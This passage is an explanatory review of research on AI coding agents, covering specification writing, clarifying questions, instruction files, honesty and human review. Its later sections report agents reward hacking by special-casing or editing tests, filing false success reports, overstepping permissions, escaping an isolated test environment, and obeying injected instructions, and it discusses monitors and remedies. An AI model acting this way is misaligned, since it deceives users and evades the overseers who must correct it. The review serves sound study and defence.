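A specification is faithful if it accepts exactly the behaviour that the informal description allows. If it is too weak, a verifier may certify a wrong program, and if it is too strong, correct programs will fail. (Researchers call these two requirements soundness and completeness, but Lahiri uses the words the opposite way round from the benchmark described next.)

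*Verus-SpecGym* (Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues, 2026) measures faithfulness with Verus-SpecBench, a benchmark of 581 problems from the programming contest website Codeforces. For each problem, an agent reads the description and writes a specification for the verifier Verus, consisting of a precondition for the inputs and a postcondition for the outputs. The researchers then test whether the specification accepts valid inputs and correct outputs and rejects invalid inputs and wrong outputs. Many of the test cases come from contestants who had tried to break each other's programs. The average problem has over 200 cases, and a specification passes only if it handles all of them correctly.

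Gemini 3.1 Pro passed on 77.8% of the problems, GPT-5.3 Codex on 57.8% and Claude Opus 4.6 on 51.1%. Three open models passed on 21.5% to 25.5%, partly because many of their specifications did not compile. Stronger models have since come out, so these scores probably understate what agents can do at the end of 2026.

Weak specifications were a common failure. If Agarwal and colleagues had tested only valid inputs and correct outputs, GPT-5.3 Codex would have scored 77% instead of 58%. The model also often missed its own errors, approving 49 of the 191 incorrect specifications it was asked to review.

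GPT-5.3 Codex could often solve a programming problem that it had failed to specify correctly. Agarwal and colleagues found that it had solved 153 of the 187 problems in Python for which it had written a wrong Verus specification. Models are trained on far more Python than Verus, which may explain some of the difference. Even so, a team cannot assume that an agent that writes good code will also write good specifications.

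Contest problem descriptions are unusually complete because the organisers have to be fair to thousands of contestants. Verus-SpecBench therefore tests how well a model translates a full description, not whether it detects that something is missing.

### Agents that ask and agents that guess

An agent can often fill in missing requirements by asking the user, but knowing when to ask is difficult. In *Ambig-SWE*, Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues (2025) removed details from ordinary bug reports and found that agents that asked the user about them did up to 74% better than agents that could not.

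*HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents ask for help when a task is unclear. It used 300 tasks, half in software engineering and half in writing database queries. People had put three to five gaps into each task, such as a missing value, an ambiguous request or two contradictory instructions. The agents could ask a simulated colleague, who answered only questions about the gaps. When given all the information, the four models solved 67% to 85% of the software tasks within three attempts. When they had to decide for themselves whether to ask, the best solved 9%.

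The drop is so steep partly because an agent had to fill every gap to pass. On the software tasks, the models found between 24% and 36% of the gaps. An agent with an independent 36% chance of finding each of four gaps would find all four less than 2% of the time. With an 80% chance per gap, it would find all four about 41% of the time. Small improvements in asking could therefore raise the success rate considerably. Trinh and colleagues trained a fairly small model by rewarding it for good questions, and it got better at both asking and finishing tasks.

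Asking questions before the work starts is not enough. On the database tasks, most gaps became visible only once the agent had seen the data. Claude Opus 4.6 found 61% of the gaps when it could explore the database and 11% when it had only the task description.

An agent can also ask too many questions. One that asked 50 questions to fill four of five gaps would waste most of the user's time, and Brun and colleagues warn that too much user involvement defeats the purpose of automation. *CONTRA* (2026) describes a method that asks only questions whose answers would change what the program does. On a benchmark of ambiguous programming problems, the method found more of the necessary questions than Claude Code did with the same model, and scored better on a measure that penalises unnecessary ones.

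Newer models do much better when their instructions tell them to ask. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Clar*, built 100 tasks from real jobs on the freelance platform Upwork, each of which had paid at least $4,000. A model that knew the full requirements played the client. The agent could ask as many questions as it liked, but then had to build the software without further contact and pass every acceptance test. GPT-6 Astra did best, with 67%. Li and colleagues also ran two weaker models under different conditions:

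| Model | No questions | Questions first | Full requirements from the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 6% | 49% | 75% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 5% | 39% | 71% |

For both models, missing information caused more failures than a lack of coding skill did. Luna's success rate rose by 69 percentage points when it had the full requirements, leaving a failure rate of 25%. This is good evidence for Lahiri's view that intent is the main bottleneck, but some of the missing information was technical, such as how to start the program and what form its output should take. An agent that guessed these details wrong would fail the tests even if it fully understood the client's business.

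The agents in this experiment seldom misunderstood what the client told them. They later misdescribed 3% to 6% of the initially hidden requirements that the client had fully explained. But the simulated client knew exactly what it wanted and always replied. The museum's press office might not know what a crawler is, and an agent would have to explain why crawlers matter before asking whether to exclude them.

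### Keeping track of intent as work goes on

An agent that understood the original request can still lose track of what people want, because requirements change and early instructions are easy to miss in a long session. Two experiments in which requirements arrived in stages had opposite results.

*SWE-INTERACT* (Raghavendra, Gunjal et al., 2026) tested coding agents on 75 tasks from existing benchmarks, with a simulated user who revealed the requirements gradually. The user started with a vague request, inspected the agent's code after each round, and then asked for more. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 solved about half of the tasks when they had the full description at the start, but only about a quarter when they had to learn the requirements through conversation. About a third of the labels that the researchers gave to the failures were for requirements that the user had stated earlier and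 the agent had never built.

By contrast, Feng, Wu and colleagues found in *Benchmarking Coding Agents under Evolving Requirements* (2026) that models completed more tasks when they received the requirements in stages. They gave 12 models 61 tasks in three ways. The models completed 40% of the tasks when they received all the requirements at once, 52% when they received them in stages, and 64% when the user also reported failures along the way.

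The design of the stages probably explains much of the difference. In Feng and colleagues' tasks, each stage was a clear addition to a working program, and the benchmark checked what already worked before sending the next request. Raghavendra and colleagues' user was terse, read the code without running it, and sometimes never mentioned a requirement. An earlier dispute supports this explanation. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025) reported that models' average performance fell from 90% to 65% when instructions arrived in pieces. *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (2026) replied that the simulated users had left wrong assumptions uncorrected, and recovered much of the loss by rewriting the users' messages more clearly.

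Adding features also put earlier ones at risk. In Feng and colleagues' runs, 11.4% of the requirements that had worked failed at a later check. When a stage failed its checks, the agents got everything working again within two corrections only 15.4% of the time.

Sometimes a new instruction replaces an old one. *SpecPath* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared conversations that ended in the same requirements. In one version, the user stated the final rules directly. In another, the user first asked for the old behaviour and then replaced it. The average success rate was almost the same, at 78.8% for the direct version and 78.7% for the others. But of 100 cases in which an agent succeeded with the direct version, it failed with at least one of four equivalent versions in 35. Some of the failed programs kept a rule that the user had withdrawn. The 35 cases are weaker evidence than they appear,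 because an agent that failed 10% of its runs at random, whatever the conversation, would also fail at least one of four runs about 34% of the time. The experiment also used only five tasks.

Instructions can also get lost in very long sessions, because a model can take in only a limited amount of text. When a session approaches the limit, the harness replaces the earlier conversation with a summary. *TraceLab* (2026) found that this happened in 9.7% of coding sessions, and an average of 3.7 times in those sessions. *CliffCompaction* (2026) points out that details get lost or distorted as one summary feeds into the next. If each summary preserved 95% of the instructions, about 83% would survive 3.7 rounds. In the most heavily summarised 1% of these sessions, which went through 33 rounds or more, fewer than a fifth of the instructions would survive.

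Both assistants and developers can forget earlier parts of their work together. Exarhakos, Cheng and Guo (2026) interviewed eight developers for *Choose Your Own Adventure*. One kept repeating keywords from earlier prompts because the assistant forgot them. After long sessions with Claude Code, another could not recall which changes they had already made.

The reasons for design choices are even easier to lose, because often nobody states them. Burns and colleagues recommend recording how the original intent became a specification, how the specification changed, and why. Exarhakos and colleagues built a tool that does part of this by saving each prompt with the resulting code and displaying the history as a branching graph. Participants in a 20-person study found changes easier to trace with the tool than with an ordinary chat.

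A saved prompt may not contain the reason for an instruction. Suppose a developer at a museum told the agent to ignore visits from a certain network address. The prompt records the instruction, but not that the address belonged to the computer at the ticket desk. When the museum replaces that computer, someone relying on the prompt won't know that the rule has to change.

### Written specifications and instruction files

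In specification-driven development, a team keeps its requirements in a document and has the agent work from that instead of from the chat. GitHub's Spec Kit is one tool for this. The document stays intact when the harness summarises a session, and it can state the current rule without its history. It should therefore make the agent less likely to forget instructions or follow ones that have been replaced.

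It does less to show whether the instructions are right. Lahiri objects that such documents are still in ordinary language, so no program can check the code against them. Adding tests would fix this, but Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, point out that users then have to check AI-written tests against their intent as well. Replacing the document with a formal specification may not save work either. Brun and colleagues note that some are almost as hard to validate as the code.

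A complete document doesn't guarantee a complete program, either. The agents in Feng and colleagues' experiment did worst when they received everything at once. A sensible compromise is to keep the full specification in the document, give the agent one stage at a time, and rerun all the earlier tests after each stage.

A project instruction file, such as AGENTS.md, sits among the project's code and tells any agent how the team works, for example which commands run the tests and how to name things. *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, 2026) found that such files did not generally raise agents' success rates and increased the cost by over 20% on average. *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (2026) also found no gain in correctness on three Python projects, although its sample was too small to rule out a gain of less than 10 to 15 percentage points.

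The files can still be useful despite these results. Both studies measured whether the code worked, but the conventions that teams leave unwritten mostly concern other things, such as style and architecture. If the museum's file said "use the existing function to read the log", the test results would not change, but the agent would not write a second function for the same job. Gloaguen found that agents follow the instructions in these files and recommends using the files for unusual practices. General overviews of a project, which AI companies encourage developers to include, did not help.

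A team can write down only the conventions it is aware of. Developers often discover a convention when an agent breaks it and a reviewer objects. If the reviewer then adds the convention to the file, the next agent can avoid the same mistake.

### What people learn by seeing the program

People form some of their preferences only after they make a request. Brun and colleagues note that users and developers do not always know precisely what they want. If people discover what they want only by using a program, neither questions nor specifications can capture it beforehand.

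The evidence partly supports this objection. Feng and colleagues examined 147 groups of requirements that came up after the first stage of their tasks. For 85 of them (58%), the agent would have needed new information from the user or a discovery that nobody had made yet. The share may differ in ordinary projects, because the researchers designed these tasks to unfold in stages.

In the real conversations between clients and freelancers in Li and colleagues' benchmark, an average of 69% of the requirements missing from the first request appeared in the first quarter of the conversation. Some clients may already have seen a first version by then, since the messages do not show when the freelancer started building. Still, the gains from asking clients questions in the same benchmark show that clients know many things they have not said.

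For the rest, an agent can build a rough version quickly and let people react to it. When software took weeks to write, people could lose weeks of work on a wrong first version before finding out what somebody wanted. Now the press office could see a trial list the same afternoon and notice the logo at once. A prototype can also reveal a misreading that all of a model's candidate programs share, which TiCoder's questions cannot do. If a request has two plausible readings, the agent could build both. Several developers whom Exarhakos and colleagues interviewed wanted to compare versions side by side but said their tools did not let them.

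Prototypes work best for checking what people can see. The office would spot a logo in the list, but it might mistake a page that crawlers visit all night for a popular one. A short demonstration is unlikely to reveal a security flaw. The ticket buyers whose names appear in the booking URLs will not be there to object, so someone has to write their privacy into the specification before the list goes public.

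## Honesty and staying within granted authority

An agent can have the full specification, including the privacy rules, and the skill to carry it out, and still be a poor colleague. It might make the museum's tests pass without counting visits correctly, report a check it never ran, or change the server's settings when the developer asked only for a new endpoint. Greater skill does not prevent these failures and can make them harder to notice.

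### Error, reward hacking and deception

Suppose a typo in one of the museum's tests makes it expect 13 visits from a log that has 12, so no correct function can pass it. An agent might accidentally run an old copy of the tests, see them pass and report success, which is an honest error. It might write a function that returns 13 for exactly that log, which is reward hacking, because the code passes the test without doing the task the test is meant to check. Or it might see the test fail and report that it passed, which is deception, at least in the sense that the report contradicts what the agent had found.

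Honest errors suggest a lack of skill or care, and more capable models should make fewer of them. Reward hacking means the agent is trying to pass the check rather than do the intended task, so a more capable model may just find cleverer ways to pass. Deception damages trust the most because people can no longer rely on the agent's other reports.

The finished code would reveal the special case for 13, but it would look the same whether the cause was the mix-up with the old tests or the false report. A log of the agent's actions can distinguish the two because it shows which tests ran and their results. The model's written reasoning can also show what it had noticed, and *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) treats such reasoning as a way to find the causes of an incident. But this reasoning may be getting less useful. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI found a substantial decline in how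 much GPT-6 Astra's reasoning reveals about possible misbehaviour.

A log of an agent's actions can mislead if nobody reads the agent's report alongside it. In *Truthgate*, Ghosh (2026) gave a small model tasks with contradictory tests. Nine runs looked like false claims of success when judged by actions alone, but in all nine the agent had edited the contradictory test and said so in its report.

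### How training can reward the shortcut

Reinforcement learning strengthens any behaviour that led to a passing score, including shortcuts. Suppose a model makes 100 attempts at a hard coding task, and a program scores them. In four attempts, the model solves the task properly. In six others, it recognises the test's input and returns the expected answer. The program passes all ten, so training strengthens both approaches, but it strengthens the shortcut more because the shortcut passed more often. The next 100 attempts will probably contain more shortcuts.

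Faulty tests make this worse. *Simulated Users & Sad AIs* cites an OpenAI audit of part of SWE-bench Verified, in which 18.8% of the audited tasks had tests for behaviour that was not in the problem description. A model trained on such tasks would do better by working out what the tests check than by following the description.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes a real training run in which attempts to find hidden files or evaluation code became more common, and training then reinforced them. Using AI models as graders does not reliably solve the problem. According to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*, one automated grader at OpenAI marked some answers correct although the agent had obtained its data without permission. In October, another grader tried to submit fraudulent reports.

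### How often agents game the check

*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) altered the tests in existing benchmarks to contradict the task descriptions, much like the museum's test with 13 visits. The instructions told agents to stop and explain any faulty test, so any agent that passed had violated them. GPT-5 passed 76% of the SWE-bench problems in which one expected answer was altered, but only 2.9% of the short programming problems altered in the same way. Some agents edited the tests, which the instructions forbade, and others wrote special cases into the code.

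Ghosh tested newer models on the short problems. Claude Sonnet 5.5 passed 21.7% of 180 impossible tasks, while the larger Opus 5.5 passed 2.8% and the smaller Haiku 5.5 passed 1.7%. Sonnet passed 43% of the tasks with a single altered answer and none of those with contradictory tests, which a single special case cannot satisfy.

An agent may also cheat when honest work is possible. In *BAITBENCH*, Prasad, Anto and colleagues (2026) asked agents to build statistical prediction models and planted a flaw in the data. In one task, the same users or devices appeared in both the training data and the public test data, so an agent could look up much of the answer instead of predicting it. Seven agents exploited such flaws in 57% of runs. In half of the runs, agents were told only to get the best score, so an agent that used the overlap arguably did what it was told. But when the instructions prohibited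 such shortcuts, the rate was still 54%. Six of the seven agents had shown that they recognised the problem in at least 88% of the runs in which they exploited it.

Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026), in *SpecBench*, had agents build 30 systems, from a small file reader to an operating system kernel. The agents could see tests of separate features, but not the tests that combined those features. Nearly all their programs passed the visible tests, but many failed the hidden ones. The largest gaps between the visible and hidden pass rates grew by about 27 percentage points for every tenfold increase in code size. Zhao and colleagues use the whole gap as their measure of reward hacking. One agent was clearly reward hacking when it wrote a 2,900-line table of memorised test inputs instead of a compiler. But an agent that builds each feature well and joins them badly has made an ordinary mistake,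 and weaker models had larger gaps, which is what ordinary mistakes would produce.

Researchers find much less of this on everyday tasks. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026) screened 504 steps by four coding agents. No agent added a marker to skip a test, and an agent's version never passed while the original tests failed. In *Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases* (2026), 14 agent set-ups were run 12 times each, and most never took a shortcut while reporting the job as done. Twelve runs is a small sample, but the low rates suggest that hacking is concentrated in tasks where honest work cannot pass or a shortcut is unusually tempting. Real projects contain such tasks because people sometimes write faulty tests.

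### False reports of success

Developers who delegate a task to an agent often learn what happened only from its report. In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) checked 435 reports from real coding sessions against the records of the work and found at least one unfaithful claim in 37% of them. In a separate case, an agent reported that its fix ensured certain database tables existed. When the user restarted the server, the same errors came back because the agent's new routine discarded every instruction it was supposed to run.

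That agent had made a real change and misjudged its effect. Yang and colleagues also count a claim as unfaithful if it goes further than the agent's evidence, so the 37% figure doesn't measure how often agents lie. After a user challenged a false claim, resolving it still took 4.3 more user turns on average and about 13 minutes of recorded agent time.

Agents' reporting mistakes mostly overstate success. In *AgentSWE* (2026), all nine unsupported reports on building or improving software claimed completion, and the records contradicted none of the 21 reports that admitted partial completion or failure. Random mistakes would sometimes make the work sound worse than it was. A habit of announcing success would produce this pattern without any plan to deceive, and training could easily reinforce that habit if graders like confident endings. Developers therefore have more reason to believe an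 agent when it admits failure than when it claims success.

Agents may be more candid when someone asks. In Ghosh's main experiment, models from the Claude 5.5 family special-cased a test 55 times and disclosed it every time when asked for a final report. Sonnet and Opus mentioned none of their 52 cases without being asked, but they had mostly written no visible text, so they omitted the special-casing rather than denied it. Ghosh also gave Sonnet a way to run commands that the instructions falsely described as unrecorded, and Sonnet didn't use it in any of its four remaining cheats. With so few cases, this is only mild evidence against deliberate concealment.

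IT-Online's *OpenAI discloses new agent issues, sets up reporting framework* (2026) reports that, during the training of GPT-5.6 Sol, some of the summaries the model wrote of its own long sessions contained instructions to hide mistakes from the user and to invent missing data. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Discloses Six New AI Safety Incidents, Rolls Out Formal Reporting Framework* says this happened in roughly 2% of the model's summaries and a much lower share of GPT-6 Astra's. An instruction to hide a mistake is hard to explain as an honest error, because the model must have registered the mistake to write it.

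### Doing more than the user allowed

Lim and Neo (2026), in *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, distinguish overeagerness from scheming. A scheming model pursues goals that differ from the user's, while an overeager one pursues the user's goal but takes surprising, sometimes reckless steps. The results can be serious, and *SNARE* (2026) refers to real incidents in which agents deleted records or wiped databases.

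Lim and Neo tested three coding models by continuing 100 real coding sessions, with an AI model simulating the user and the computer's responses. The continuations looked about as real as the original sessions, which matters because models may behave better when they recognise a test. Average overeagerness was between 1.4 and 1.5 on a scale from 1 to 10, and about seven in ten sessions got the lowest score. Behaviour varied much more by situation than by model. When a model's own login failed and a colleague's was accessible, it used the colleague's in only 1 to 6 of 100 sessions, but across all the situations, rates of overstepping reached as high as 94%. After the project's instruction file explicitly told the models to leave protected files alone, two of them stopped overriding the protection, but Kimi K3 kept overriding it.

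Agents seem to rely heavily on being told their limits. In *Overeager Coding Agents*, Qu (2026) ran harmless tasks with and without a statement of what the agent was allowed to do. On Claude Code, the share of runs with unauthorised actions rose from 0% to 17.1% when Qu removed the statement. A developer can therefore prevent many such actions by stating the limits in a sentence or two, but a human colleague asked to repair the museum's endpoint would not need to be told that the ticket system is off limits.

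### Whose instructions the agent obeys

A language model receives the developer's request, the project's files and the web pages it opens as one stream of text. Anyone who can add to that text can try to give the model orders, an attack called prompt injection. Suppose the museum's agent looks up how to read a new log format, and the page contains a hidden instruction for coding agents to send the project's passwords to a certain address. An agent that obeys has taken orders from a stranger, even if it writes flawless code and truthfully reports what it did.

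The agent can't ignore all instructions in files, because some, such as those in a team's own instruction file, are meant to be followed. It has to work out who wrote each instruction and whether that person has authority over the task. Models get this wrong even when nobody is attacking them. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a case in which a user told a model to post its results only to an internal chat. The public project it was working on had instructions for contributors to publish their results on GitHub. The model followed the project's instructions and got around restrictions on outside access to do so, although the project had no right to give it permission. During the Hugging Face incident, another agent had recognised that a step was unauthorised, but took it after a fellow agent, which also had no right to give permission, posted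 a message to go ahead.

OpenAI is building training tasks that teach models to distrust unauthorised instructions. Until that works reliably, it is safer to limit the harm an agent can do by following such instructions, for example by not giving it access to passwords it could send to someone.

### The incidents of 2026

The Hugging Face incident is the largest that OpenAI has described. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing models' ability to find security flaws, with fewer safeguards than its products have. The models escaped their isolated environment and broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and of Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and data. They were mainly looking for answers to the test, which is a form of reward hacking. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed in an unauthorised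 message exchange were among those 198.

OpenAI then began to publish other cases, and Forlini counts 19 by mid-October, most from May or June. One model downloaded 24 years of hospital bed data from a government website that had refused it access. Another paid for something with cryptocurrency from a wallet its testers had not given it. In both cases, the question of permission or ethics came up in the model's reasoning before it went ahead. All four cases published that week happened in June, and OpenAI did not know about three of them until August or September.

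These cases don't show how often models misbehave, as OpenAI itself pointed out, according to Global News' *OpenAI reports 6 more AI “misalignment” incidents after Hugging Face breach*. Many involved unreleased models in training or testing, so they are better evidence of what models may do than of what happens in an ordinary developer's project. For everyday use, AINews reports that OpenAI monitored tens of millions of sessions of its internal coding agents and found each common kind of misbehaviour in less than 1% of them. That can still be many sessions, since 0.1% of ten million is 10,000.

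METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases across several companies in which agents clearly acted against their users' intentions, 25 of which involved both overreach and deception. In five, the agent took steps that could have fooled the user even on closer review. None of the agents effectively disabled a monitor or erased the evidence, so METR concludes that routine monitoring could have caught every case. But METR mostly depends on what companies choose to report, and most of its cases come from models from early 2026.

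### Why OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the model had behaved more deceptively in tests than its predecessor and sometimes did not accurately disclose what it had done. It also went beyond its authorised task without checking back. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model fell short on scope, authorisation and how it described its work to the user.

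The model was better in other ways. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that it was less prone to "model laziness", or stopping before a task is finished. Jain described a trade-off between pushing through obstacles and staying within permissions. A model has to distinguish obstacles it should overcome, such as a failing test, from those it should respect, such as a refused login.

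There was another sign that newer models can be worse in this respect. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that the UK's AI Security Institute found GPT-6 Astra more likely than two earlier OpenAI models to carry out unauthorised attacks in simulations. So a model's growing task horizon doesn't indicate how honest or restrained it is. OpenAI's decision to pause the GPT-6.1 Astra release does show that a company will sometimes hold back a more capable model over such concerns.

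### Over-persistence, poor set-up or misalignment

OpenAI attributes much of the Hugging Face incident to conditions that it can change. The models had learned to keep trying, many tasks had no known solution, and the test offered no good way to give up. The usual safeguards were also missing. OpenAI later measured how readily a model would attack infrastructure in the same test, and found that ChatGPT's normal instructions and surrounding software could reduce this tendency by a factor of more than 100. On this view, most incidents happen when an overly persistent agent works in a badly prepared environment, and better preparation would prevent them.

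The writer Zvi Mowshowitz rejects that reading on the blog thezvi. He argues that a model that circumvents its restrictions to finish a task, when the user obviously would not want that, is misaligned in the most classic sense, however the behavior came about. Users are also harmed whatever the agent intended, as when a museum loses its booking records to an agent that was trying to help.

Persistence also does not explain some of the evidence. If frustration drove reward hacking, the hacking should follow repeated failures. Ghosh found that the number of earlier failed test runs did not distinguish the cheats from other runs, and 16 of the 55 cheats were in the agent's first version of the code, before it had run any tests. The set-up clearly has a large effect on how often models misbehave, but it explains less about why some of them noticed that they lacked permission and carried on.

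### Remedies and their measured effect

The easiest remedy is to give the agent an acceptable way to stop. When Zhong and colleagues let agents flag a faulty task for a person, GPT-5's cheating rate on tasks with contradictory tests fell from 54% to 9%, and the rate for OpenAI's o3 fell from 49% to 12%. Claude Opus 4.1 improved much less.

Plain instructions can help too. Ghosh added single sentences to Sonnet 5.5's instructions on the same 60 impossible tasks:

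| Added sentence | Tasks on which Sonnet cheated |
|---|---|
| None | 22 |
| An AI reviewer will read the full transcript | 8 |
| A person will review the work | 6 |
| The session is recorded | 6 |
| Do not special-case the tests | 1 |

Sonnet solved as many of the original, solvable tasks as before. But in Prasad and colleagues' experiment, a similar prohibition lowered the rate by only six percentage points. The models were different, and recognising a special case for one test is easier than judging whether a statistical method is valid. Instructions are worth writing, but they are not reliable enough to depend on alone.

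Narrow permissions work whether or not the agent cooperates. When Zhong and colleagues hid the tests, successful cheating fell almost to zero, but agents also solved fewer of the ordinary problems. When agents could read the tests but not change them, their performance on ordinary problems recovered. They could no longer edit the tests, but they could still write special cases to pass them. Isolated environments also limit what an agent can reach. They can have flaws, as the Hugging Face incident showed, and a persistent agent may find one that the developers did not know about.

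A log helps catch whatever gets through, if the agent cannot edit it. In a demonstration by Ghosh, rewriting the agent's own transcript once hid two actions from a simple automatic judge, but a separate signed log preserved them. A person or a program also has to read the log. In Ghosh's experiment, an AI judge caught all 55 cheats, while fixed rules caught 27. Zhong and colleagues' AI monitors caught 86–89% of cheating on short problems but only 42–65% on SWE-bench, which has more complicated code. OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the models broke into Hugging Face.

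Futurism's *Coming Out of Alignment* describes a 2025 experiment by OpenAI and the evaluation group Apollo Research, in which training for honesty made models withhold or distort relevant information roughly 30 times less often. Some serious failures remained, and the result is hard to interpret because the models often realised they were being tested. OpenAI also acknowledges that such training may either remove the behaviour or teach a model to hide it better, and that the two would look the same from outside.

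Independent assessment cannot fully resolve that doubt, but it makes the public evidence less dependent on the company that sells the model. METR found more than 100 cheating solutions in its own evaluations of companies' models, and it investigated the Hugging Face incident separately with Redwood Research, another AI safety group. Global News reports that OpenAI acknowledged some incidents only after third parties had made them public. OpenAI has since set itself deadlines of six working days for cases that are ready to publish and up to 12 for those that need a closer look. The deadlines are voluntary, and Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project, an AI watchdog, told Fortune that the US transparency laws passed so far would not have covered such events.

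## Human review and calibrated trust

Training, clear instructions and narrow permissions prevent many bad changes, but others still reach the reviewer who decides whether to merge them. The reviewer may overtrust the assistant, relying on it more than its work deserves, or undertrust it, relying on it too little. Trust is calibrated when the reviewer relies on the assistant as much as its work deserves.

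### Two reviewers with the same acceptance rate

Suppose an agent makes 100 changes to the museum's website and gets 90 of them right. Two reviewers each accept 90 changes. One can nearly always tell a good change from a bad one. The other has no time to read anything and rejects ten at random. On average, they get these results:

| Reviewer | Right, accepted | Wrong, accepted | Right, rejected | Wrong, rejected |
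|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reads every change | 89 | 1 | 1 | 9 |
| Rejects ten at random | 81 | 9 | 9 | 1 |

Accepting a wrong change is overtrust, and rejecting a right one is undertrust. Suppose two reviewers check the same 100 changes, 10 of which are wrong, and each accepts 90. The first rejects nine wrong changes and one right one. The second chooses at random and rejects one wrong change and nine right ones. Both have an acceptance rate of 90%, but the first rejects 90% of the wrong changes and the second rejects 10%. To calculate that share, someone has to find out independently which changes were wrong.

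The acceptance rate becomes even less informative as assistants improve. If an agent gets 99 changes in 100 right, someone who approves every change without reading it will make one mistake in 100 and may look like a careful reviewer for months.

### How well developers judge their assistants

*Evolution of Programmers' Trust in Generative AI Programming Assistants* (Shah, Porter and colleagues, 2025) describes an early experiment by Perry and colleagues in which people with an AI assistant wrote significantly more insecure code than people without one, yet were more confident that their code was secure. Models have changed too much since then for the result to show how secure AI-written code is now, but it clearly shows that an assistant can make people more confident in their code even when the code is worse.

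Shah and colleagues followed 71 computer science students who used GitHub Copilot on an existing program of about 23,500 lines. The students first attended an 80-minute class, in which the instructor explained how models like Copilot work and showed some of Copilot's mistakes. They then had ten days to add a feature with Copilot's help. They rated their agreement with six statements on a scale from 1 to 5 before the class, after the class and after the project.

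Their sense that they could predict Copilot's behaviour rose most, from 2.59 to 3.83. Agreement that its output was as good as a highly competent person's rose from 2.73 to 3.14. Reassuringly, their willingness to believe unconfirmed output hardly changed, from 2.42 to 2.55.

These averages combine students whose trust moved in opposite directions. After the project, 39% said their trust had risen and 37% said it had fallen. Most of those whose trust rose mentioned correct code, and just over half of those whose trust fell mentioned incorrect code. The researchers did not compare each student's trust with how often Copilot was right for that student, so the students may have become better calibrated or merely more confident in their predictions.

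Experienced developers can also misjudge how much an AI assistant speeds up their work. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) report a randomised trial at METR with 16 developers, who had worked on their open-source projects for an average of five years. The developers listed 246 real tasks, which were randomly assigned to allow or forbid AI. They expected AI to shorten the tasks by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had shortened them by 20%. In fact, tasks took 19% longer when they could use AI.

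The developers mostly used Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, so the slowdown itself is out of date. In August 2025, METR began a larger trial, which collected data on 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) estimated that AI reduced task time by 18% for the ten developers who had taken part before and by 4% for the 47 new ones, though neither result was statistically significant.

METR thinks the true effect was probably larger. Some developers refused to take part because they did not want to work without AI, and 30% to 50% of participants held back tasks for the same reason. One participant finished none of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI. METR also cut pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably discouraged more people from joining. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) says that newer models appear to speed developers up materially, but that this kind of trial can no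 longer measure by how much.

Developers seem to have some idea of where AI helps. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) reanalysed the data and found a speedup of 12% on tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially, compared with 6% overall. Developers can therefore rank tasks fairly well and still be wrong about the total benefit. The METR trials measured time, which is much easier to notice than a hidden security flaw, so developers probably judge the security of AI-written code less well than the time AI saves.

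### How review copes with the volume

Reviewers have much more code to review than they used to. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, cites Anthropic's report that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. In *The Pulse*, a newsletter for software engineers, Gergely recalls that engineering directors began to describe review as the new bottleneck around January 2026.

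Companies that sell code review tools paid for much of the survey evidence. *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026) describes a survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders that the publication LeadDev conducted and CodeRabbit, one of these companies, sponsored. Review capacity was the biggest bottleneck in software delivery for 45% of respondents, and 67% said pull requests had grown. Most respondents (82%) said developers still manually review most or all AI-written code before merging it. But only 26% were very confident that they understood such code as thoroughly as human-written code, and 68% said reviewers don't consistently know which changes need a closer look.

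Sonar, which also sells code review tools, surveyed more than 1,100 developers in October 2025. It found that 96% did not fully trust AI-written code to work correctly, and 38% found it harder to review than a colleague's. It also found that 48% always check AI-generated code before committing it, while the other 52% include people who check some of the time. ITPro's *So much for 'trust but verify'* misreported this in its headline, which stated that nearly half of developers don't check AI-generated code. Sonar's results don't contradict LeadDev's 82%, because developers commit code to their own copy of a project first, and a colleague may review it later, before the merge.

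Public records of pull requests are a useful comparison because they do not rely on self-reports. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) compared agents' and people's pull requests in the same projects. About 71% of the agents' pull requests had a recorded review, a slightly higher share than for people's. But AI agents alone reviewed 58% of those reviewed pull requests, both agents and people reviewed 34%, and people alone reviewed 8%. A person therefore left a recorded review on only about 30% of all the agents' pull requests. About a quarter of people's comments on the agents' pull requests were instructions to an agent.

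*On Autopilot?* (2026) found that 79% of merged pull requests that people made with AI received no review or comment from anyone else. However, *Who Pays the Review Cost?* cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which AI-written code needed 11.8% more rounds of review. These records leave out some checking, since a maintainer can read a change without commenting, and whoever directed the agent may have read it before submitting it.

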